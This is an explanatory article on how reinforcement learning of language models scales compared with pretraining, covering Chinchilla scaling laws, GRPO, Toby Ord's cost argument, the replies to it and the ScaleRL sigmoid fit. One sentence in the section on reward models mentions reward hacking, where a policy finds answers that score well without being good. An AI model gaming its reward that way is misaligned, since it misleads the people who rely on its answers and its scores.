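# How well reinforcement learning scales compared with pretraining, and which tasks gain most from it

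## How the two stages of training work, and how scaling is measured

A large language model is a program that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Developers then usually train the base model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

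Pretraining used most of the compute for years, but that has changed quickly. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining's share of their compute fell from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for everything after pretraining, including RL, rose from 5% to 55%. The later figures are estimates, but the shift is too large to be an artefact. Whether the shift was a good use of compute depends on how much better a model gets as compute grows, which is what researchers mean by scaling. They have been able to quantify this for pretraining since 2020, while the measurements for RL are newer, rougher and in different units.

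### Pretraining and its scaling laws

The loss measures how well pretraining has worked. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. The average loss over every token in a test text is the cross-entropy loss, which some authors call log-perplexity.

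Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Total training compute C is therefore roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, provided that model size and data grew suitably. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the remaining loss by 11%. The result was important because this power law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve had to flatten before it reached zero.

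A law of this kind leaves open whether to spend compute on a bigger model or on more text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained more than 400 models and used three methods, one of which was to hold compute fixed, vary the model size and find the size with the lowest loss. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

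Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For about the same compute they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They summarised their runs in a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

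In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from one of the paper's plots and found that the published constants were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit has a floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original. It also gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, while the original constants implied about 70. With the corrected constants, Gopher's calculated loss is 2.00, which is the floor plus 0.05 for limited size and 0.13 for limited data. Chinchilla's is 1.97, with about 0.08 from each source. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and data, would remove about a third of the loss above the floor, and another tenfold increase would remove a third of the remainder.

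Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible readings of the parameter counts in the original paper, differing by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter under all three. Developers nonetheless exceed it on purpose, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run, even though training it this way uses compute inefficiently. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 214 for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 484 for Kimi K2, counting only the parameters that K2 uses on any one token.

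Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included that trade-off in the scaling law. They fitted the law to 106 models of under a billion parameters and counted the compute each used for repeated attempts at every question. This shifted the best choice to much smaller models trained far past Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The same reasoning should apply to RL, which also has a model generate enormous numbers of attempts, but they checked only that their result held after SFT.

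In experiments on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the formula also fits poorly when compute is plentiful and text is scarce, because it treats shortages of compute and text as independent. Its constants depend on the training recipe and the text used. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public datasets and recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data multiplied the value of a unit of compute by 12, and better model design multiplied it by 3.7.

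Pretraining also continues to improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those figures to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Pachocki's chart plots them by date, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from more spending.

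### Reinforcement learning, step by step

One round of RL on a language model starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model, called the policy in RL, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, so it can produce several different attempts at the same prompt, called rollouts. A scorer gives each complete rollout a number, and an update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better rollouts more probable and those in worse rollouts less probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

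The scorer can be an automatic check or a reward model. An automatic check provides a verifiable reward, for example by comparing an answer with a known one, running software tests, checking a proof or applying the rules of a game. A reward model is a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model in 2022. According to Lambert, developers added verifiable rewards to the standard recipe in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale RL the centre of that recipe in 2025. A verifiable reward takes few resources to compute and leaves little room for dispute. Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no automatic check, but a reward model can still score them. Because its score is only a prediction of human ratings, the policy may find answers that score well without being good, which is one form of reward hacking.

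Raw scores are not enough for the update, because a correct answer to an easy problem should count for less than a correct answer to a hard one. The program needs to know how much better a rollout did than expected. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate what to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1 and which *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes as the most common choice in public work on reasoning models, drops that network and compares the rollouts on one prompt with each other. For rollout *i* with reward *r*, the advantage is

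$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the two successes together have as much weight as the six failures. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training makes a good step in a failed attempt less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure.

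If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight succeed. In both cases, the eight rollouts use compute but the model learns nothing from them. How often this happens depends on the model's chance of success. With a 25% chance, a group of eight contains both successes and failures about 90% of the time. With a 1% or 99% chance, it does so only 8% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves sometimes, and if the base model never succeeds, this kind of RL has no successes to reinforce.

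As the model improves during training, more and more prompts produce groups in which every answer is correct. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards those prompts and draws new ones until the batch is full. This requires extra rollouts, but *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* reports that the faster learning makes up for them.

DAPO also changes how much one update can raise a token's probability. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and stops rewarding increases beyond a factor of 1.2. A token that starts at 1% is therefore rewarded only up to 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% can be rewarded up to 100%. This keeps unlikely tokens unlikely, and the model drifts towards giving the same answer every time. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28 to allow more exploration.

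The compute needed for RL varies with the task far more than the compute needed for pretraining does. It includes generating and scoring the rollouts as well as updating the model. Lambert shows figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI. The median rollout took 7 minutes in mathematics and science. In software engineering, it took 93 minutes and 249 turns of acting and reading the result.

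### Loss against score

The result of RL is usually a success rate. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems. The averaging matters. A model with a 25% chance on every problem has a pass@8 of 90%. A model with a 50% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest has the same pass@1, 25%, but its pass@8 is just under 50%. Training can thus raise pass@1 by making a model more dependable on problems it could already solve now and then, and leave the range of solvable problems where it was.

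Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage at all. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese outlet oaoage, reports Anthropic's comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, yet they score 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to RL. RL probably doesn't account for all of it, because o3 also writes out long reasoning before it answers and so uses more inference compute on each question.

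A deeper mismatch is that a success rate stops at 100%, while loss has no upper bound and nobody knows exactly where its floor lies. The published loss curves are still falling. Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, a commentary on the ScaleRL study of RL compute, calls accuracy on RL tasks "a far more bounded measure than next token prediction". Near the top of the scale, the same gain in score removes a much larger share of the remaining errors. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of them, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten in every eleven.

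Some of the apparent difference between the stages may be due to this choice of measure. Roberts and colleagues note that an S-shaped curve fits the relationship between average task accuracy and loss well. If people judged pretraining by test scores, it would also show a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling-off, even though its loss follows a smooth power law.

### Three shapes of curve

Papers on scaling nearly always plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Three kinds of curve appear on these plots, and the figures below are invented to show how they differ. In the power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the errors. In the straight line, each tenfold increase adds 15 points to the score. In the S-curve, the score levels off at 70%.

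| Compute | Power law | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 55% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 70% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 88% | 85% | 70% |

Under the power law, gains shrink steadily but never end. The power law plots as a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the floor has been subtracted. The book also warns that the exponent can differ between ranges of compute, so a fit in one range may not hold in the next. When the quantity is a percentage, a straight line with only the horizontal axis logarithmic can only describe part of some other curve, because two more steps would take it to 115%.

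The S-curve is misleading because it gains 29 points with each tenfold increase in compute from 10 to 1,000 units, which looks like a steep straight line. Extending that line predicts 93% at 10,000 units, but the true value is 69%. A short range of measurements therefore cannot show whether a trend will continue or is about to stop, even if the points fit a line perfectly. Interconnects says an RL run usually rises quickly and then saturates slowly, often with roughly 80% of the gain in the first few steps.

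### Four questions for every case

Comparing a mathematics model with a chess engine or a walking robot requires the same four pieces of information about each. Pretraining provides the standard for all of them.

The gain from scaling is predictable if the results of smaller training runs can be used to forecast the result of a larger one. In pretraining, this works even away from the Chinchilla ratio. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes using smaller experiments to forecast the loss of a model trained on 32 times the recommended amount of text.

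The slope is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. It means little without the range over which it was measured, because an S-curve is many times steeper near the middle than near the top.

A run's ceiling is the score it approaches as compute increases. A steep slope can be worthless if the ceiling is low, and a run that stopped early may not show where its ceiling is.

To see how far the gains from pretraining extend beyond the kind of data used in training, Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on web pages like those in the training set. The loss on books and Wikipedia was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in step with the loss on web pages.

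## OpenAI's reasoning models and the argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Most of the argument about how RL scales goes back to two charts OpenAI published on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before answering. The charts, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plot o1's pass@1 on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, against compute on a logarithmic axis. One chart varies the compute used for RL, and the other varies inference compute, so that the model reasons for longer on each problem. In both, the points rise along a nearly straight line.

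OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function selected from 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o averaged 12%. The company said that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but didn't explain how.

OpenAI (2025) reported that o3, released in April 2025, used a further tenfold increase in both training compute and inference-time reasoning, and likened the result to the "more compute = better performance" trend of its GPT pretraining. A chart in the launch video plots AIME scores against RL compute, covering a thousandfold range for o1 and another factor of ten for o3. Over the full range, the score rises from about 26% to about 88%, or roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the line does not visibly bend.

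### From two slopes to a factor of 10,000

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, took these same curves as evidence that RL scales badly. He compared the slopes of the two o1 charts, which both cover a hundredfold range of compute. OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but it later published a version with relative labels that confirms the range. Over that range, the score rises from about 20% to about 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to about 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute for inference and 10,000 times as much for RL.

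The exact factor depends on the shape of the curve. Straight lines through these readings give about 4,300 for the o1 chart and 7,400 for the o3 chart. Ord expects the lines to be the middle of an S-curve, and fitting a logistic S-curve to the same readings gives about 11,000 for o1 and 4,500 for o3. These are all near 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so rounding to that figure doesn't weaken the argument much.

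Ord also found that o3 matches o1 on AIME with about a third as many tokens per answer. That agrees with the slopes, because if accuracy rises half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute, ten times more RL should be worth √10, or about 3.2, times more inference. GPT-5 likewise matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This is weaker support, because Ord does not know how much RL compute went into GPT-5 and infers the tenfold increase from the pattern he is testing. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining cannot explain the differences between them, though better training data and algorithms still could.

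The evidence comes from one company, and the training curves cover only one exam. Ord argues that other companies cannot be scaling RL much better, since their base models and reasoning models are about as good as OpenAI's. This does not follow, because two companies whose RL scales differently can still reach the same score if they used different amounts of compute, and neither publishes the amount.

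AIME scores are also close to the maximum. OpenAI reported that, with a Python interpreter, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 exam and the smaller o4-mini scored 99.5%. A curve that has reached 88% has to flatten soon, however much more the model could learn, so AIME can't show how far RL can improve a model.

### The step to a million

Ord then asked how much RL would match a whole generation of pretraining. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. To convert this into RL he borrowed an exchange rate from two earlier studies, Andy Jones's work on board games in 2021 and an analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023. Both estimated that a model needs roughly 1,000 times more inference compute to match the benefit of 100 times more training compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, the chain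 is

$$10^{2}\ \text{(pretraining)} \approx 10^{3}\ \text{(inference)} \approx 10^{6}\ \text{(RL)}$$

and one GPT-sized jump would take a million times more RL compute.

Ord calls this estimate an educated guess, and it is much less secure than the 10,000 figure. Both borrowed estimates predate reasoning models, which use inference in a new way. The exchange rate between inference and RL comes from competition mathematics, whereas a new GPT generation improved at nearly everything. The estimate also assumes that the slopes stay constant over six tenfold increases, and OpenAI has shown only four.

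Small errors also change the result greatly, because they enter as exponents. If RL had the same slope as inference, the factor of a million would fall to 1,000. If 100 times more inference were equivalent to 100 times more pretraining, it would fall to 10,000. With both changes it would be 100, and RL would scale exactly as well as pretraining.

### What a tenfold increase costs

The shallow slope mattered little at first, because RL used so little compute that a tenfold increase barely raised the total. If a developer spends *r* times as much compute on RL as on pretraining, increasing RL compute tenfold multiplies total compute by (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*). In the table, pretraining compute is set to 1.

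| RL compute before | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. A 9% increase in training cost produced an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens for every answer. This was very good value for a company with many users. Anthropic's comparison of OpenAI's models also suggests that reinforcement learning was worthwhile, since o3 gained more over GPT-4o than GPT-4.5 did from a much larger pretraining run.

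RL stops being cheap to scale around the third row. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart in which Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. That November, Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold across the industry's models, and that this had at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about half a million, which he rounds up to a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this would require five new data centres of the same size for every GPU, and five years of the world's electricity production. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

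Ord's arithmetic about cost has held up. If the SemiAnalysis estimates that Lambert reproduces are right, and most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use after pretraining goes to RL, both companies are now near the bottom row. But Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving longer reasoning as the only promising way to scale compute. That assumption no longer holds, because Cotra and Denain found pretraining loss falling faster at OpenAI in 2026.

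### How much of the gain is longer reasoning

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and also makes much longer reasoning worthwhile. The developer pays for the training once, but the longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer. Ord separated the two effects using Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 (an informal name for the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5) and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he assumes Anthropic built from Sonnet 3.6.

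He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through the points. Sonnet 3.6 lies somewhat below that line. The vertical gap between its score and the line is the gain from better training, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer reasoning. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, better training added 6 points and longer reasoning added 28. The gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 on a mock version of AIME. Longer reasoning produced between 63% and 92% of the improvement, with answers up to about 30 times as long.

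Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who compiled the data for Epoch AI, had put the split between training and output length closer to half and half. When Sonnet 3.7 ran with thinking mode off, they attributed its entire gain over 3.6 to training. But even in that mode, it wrote about twice as much as 3.6, so part of the gain came from length. Ord's method accounts for this better, although the mock AIME figures depend on extending a straight line near the bottom of the scale, where an S-curve would be flatter.

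The split is weaker evidence about RL than it may appear, because RL made the extra tokens useful. Sonnet 3.6 could not have made the same gains simply by writing 30 times more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that RL lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. There is no exchange rate between RL and inference for such tasks, and a comparison of slopes on AIME does not capture them.

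The same ambiguity affects the original o1 charts. The training chart does not show how long the model reasoned at each stage of training. If its answers lengthened, as they usually do in RL, some of the 33-point gain came from longer reasoning, and the slope at a fixed reasoning length would be shallower than the chart's.

### Few bits from each rollout

Ord connects the poor scaling with a shortage of information, which he had measured in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so each token of pretraining text can teach a model at most that much. Once a model knows how common each token is, it has about 11 bits per token left to learn. Late in training, when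 it can predict text well, it has about 3. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 in natural-logarithm units, which equals 2.8 bits, supports this last figure.

A pass/fail score in RL carries far less. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the expected information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The information from a pass/fail result peaks at one bit, when the success rate is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a nearly certain failure provides almost no information. The model has to write a whole rollout to get each result. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for models of o1's generation, RL supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a million tokens, it supplies at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per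 unit of compute than pretraining does.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model. At one bit per rollout, the model could have learned no more than two-thirds of a megabyte of information from the rewards.

Readers of Ord's argument objected that a constant handicap cannot produce a shallower slope. Suppose that a score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in compute *C*, and that RL wastes all but one part in 10,000 of its compute. Then

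$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10{,}000}\right) = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10} C$$

Reaching any given score takes 10,000 times as much compute, but each further tenfold increase in compute still adds *b* points. Scarce information can therefore explain why RL would take so much compute to start from scratch. It can explain the slope only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling as training continues, and falls faster than in pretraining.

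Longer rollouts can have this effect. In DeepSeek's run, the average rollout grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. When rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times more compute gives ten times more steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in steps, a tenfold increase in compute raises it by half as much as it would with rollouts of constant length. More generally, if length grows as the *k*th power of the number of steps, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is divided by *k* + 1.

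This is the most convincing explanation so far for the shallow slope, but it accounts for only a factor of two. Ord's chain of comparisons between pretraining and RL implies a factor of three, because RL needs six tenfold increases in compute to match the gain from two in pretraining. Either there are other causes or Ord's estimate is too high. Two other effects could contribute. Rewards carry less information as the success rate approaches 100%, and a model can overfit to a narrow set of training tasks, so that more training on them stops improving its test results. Developers can counter both effects with harder and more varied tasks, and they have more reason to pay for such tasks now that compute for RL is no longer cheap. They can also try to keep rollouts short.

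### What the bits are about

Counting bits ignores how useful each bit is. The essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment matters very little. *Chinchilla Scaling*'s corrected constants allow an estimate of part of this difference. Of Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token, about 2.6 are irreducible, and only about 0.2 reflect anything the model could still have learned. Counting only those bits cuts pretraining's advantage by a factor of about 13, which would reduce a gap of 10,000 to about 770.

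The rest of the reply must be that most of what can be learned from text doesn't matter for the task at hand. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues this in terms of signal and noise. Each reward in RL concerns only success at the task, while next-token prediction also trains the model to get countless incidental details right. The essay notes that RL often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which is practically impossible in pretraining. It also notes that RL works better than using SFT to train a model on its own successful attempts, even though SFT gets a training signal from every token and should win easily if only the number of bits mattered.

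Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* by restricting how much a model could store. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only a tiny set of extra numbers that adjust its weights. With 13 of these numbers (26 bytes), RL raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. Their explanation is that RL compares several attempts at the same problem, so features that go with a high reward reinforce one another and irrelevant ones cancel out. They say SFT has to learn everything in the example answer because nothing marks which parts mattered.

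The jump from 76% to 91% somewhat overstates the method's benefit. In another set-up in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% after it, again with 13 trained numbers. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is a better guide. It rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) and to 55.2% with full training, so the 13 numbers produce about two-thirds of the gain. The SFT runs also used answers the model hadn't written, which may account for part of their disadvantage. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's developers may have included similar problems in its pretraining data. Meta's Llama models needed more trained parameters than Qwen for the same result.

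Thinking Machines avoided that last problem by using a Llama base model, and found the same thing at a larger scale. Using RL to train an add-on of 3 million parameters taught the model mathematics as well as training all 8 billion of its own parameters did. This was the smallest add-on that the usual method allows for a model of that size. The run used about 320,000 rollouts, so the add-on could store far more information than the rewards provided.

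These experiments count strongly against any argument that RL must be weak because it supplies few bits. A few bits are enough to redirect a model that can already do most of the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* acknowledges that they would not be enough to teach it a language. Ord guesses that the shortage of bits limits the breadth of RL's gains more than their depth. Pretraining on a very broad range of human writing gave the early GPT models abilities their developers had not expected. He predicts that RL will produce fewer such surprises and that its gains will stay close to the tasks companies choose to train on.

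### The replies of February 2026

In its response of 16 February 2026, Epoch AI agreed with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve, longer reasoning often takes less compute than more RL. It suggested that he underrates inference, because his figures mostly leave out methods such as making many attempts and choosing the best. But it found the evidence on RL too weak to support a factor of 10,000, because the slopes are estimated from a few data points and some technical details can't be checked by anyone outside OpenAI.

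Its stronger objection is that the slope is specific to one training method. In published experiments, the newer ScaleRL recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Those runs were far smaller than o1's, so the result may not carry over. If a doubling did carry over, the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would shrink to 100-fold, and RL would scale as well as inference. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI expects that better tasks and algorithms have steepened the curve since. That is reasonable, but no company has published a version of the o1 curve for a newer method.

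Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last long. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

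This is more relevant to affordability than to the claim about slopes. Costs fall for abilities that already exist, but people who want the newest ability still pay the full price for long reasoning. Epoch AI adds that part of the trend may come from small models that imitate larger ones and do especially well on benchmarks but are brittle elsewhere.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contradicted Ord's conclusion more directly in the same month. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He said that other companies had published log-linear results for mathematics contests, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time training is multiplied by the same factor, and that Anthropic was seeing the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks.

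Amodei can see training runs that outsiders cannot, so his statement is evidence that the gains are regular and extend beyond AIME. However, he gave no figures, and he runs a company that depends on those gains. More importantly, Ord also reads the o1 and o3 charts as log-linear, so the two agree about the shape of the curve and disagree only about whether it is steep enough to be worth the money. The phrase "the same scaling" does not settle that, because a pretraining loss and a success rate have no common unit. Patel had just told Amodei that pretraining had well-known public trends over many orders of magnitude, while RL had no public scaling law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the study behind ScaleRL, had already fitted such curves, but for runs much smaller than a leading company's.

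Amodei also disagrees with Ord about breadth, and expects RL to generalise broadly as companies train on more kinds of task. He compares RL on mathematics contests with GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. Broad generalisation came with GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the web.

### Evidence from later in 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) shows log-linear growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the problems used in RL, and a smooth rise in accuracy on problems held out from training. This supports Amodei's claim about regularity, and the rise in pass@16 suggests that the model was not just becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve. The results can't settle the dispute over slope, because Meta measures RL compute in training steps. If rollouts grew longer during the run, as DeepSeek's did, later steps would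 have used more compute, and a line that is straight against steps would be shallower against compute.

Meta tried to control that length by including a penalty for thinking time in the reward. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. Then, under the penalty, it learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its answers lengthened again and its scores rose further. RL can thus make reasoning more efficient as well as longer, which fits poorly with Ord's picture of ever-growing answers. Meta did not publish how much compute the penalty saved.

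Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could use extra reasoning only up to about the length of the longest rollouts in their training. If those rollouts stopped at 100,000 tokens, letting the model reason for a million tokens at inference brought no further benefit. Some newer models keep improving well past the lengths they trained on, which he calls compute extrapolation. He measures it from the amount of compute per task below which 99% of training took place, so that a single very long rollout doesn't count as experience with long tasks.

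Compute extrapolation partly weakens Ord's argument and partly supports it. A developer whose model extrapolates can get the benefit of million-token reasoning without running million-token rollouts during RL, which reduces the growth in rollout length that flattens the training curve. But it also shifts even more of the cost from training to use, as Ord expected. Tillman thinks companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to go furthest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress.

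## ScaleRL and the shape of the reinforcement-learning curve

Outsiders could use OpenAI's charts to compare slopes but not to test a forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the first large public test in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted a formula to the early part of a run, let the run continue, and checked whether the later scores matched the formula's predictions. They did most of the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and presented the results at the ICLR conference in 2026.

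Most of Khatri and colleagues' runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to imitate worked reasoning through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL then trained it on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and received a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers held out 1,000 problems for validation and measured the average pass rate on them every 100 steps, again with 16 attempts at each. The training set never grew, so more compute meant more passes through the same problems.

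### The sigmoid law

The formula relates the validation score $R_C$ to the compute $C$ spent so far, in GPU-hours:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the score at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. The exponent $B$ sets how abruptly the score rises. With $B = 1$, reaching 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10%, while with $B = 2$ it takes 9 times as much.

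Suppose a hypothetical run starts at a score of 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.61, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. After 4,000 hours the denominator is 2, so the score is 0.30 + 0.31/2 = 0.455. After 40,000 hours the denominator is 1.1 and the score is 0.582. After 400,000 hours the denominator is 1.01 and the score is 0.607. Going from 4,000 to 40,000 hours adds almost 0.13 to the score, and the next tenfold increase adds 0.025.

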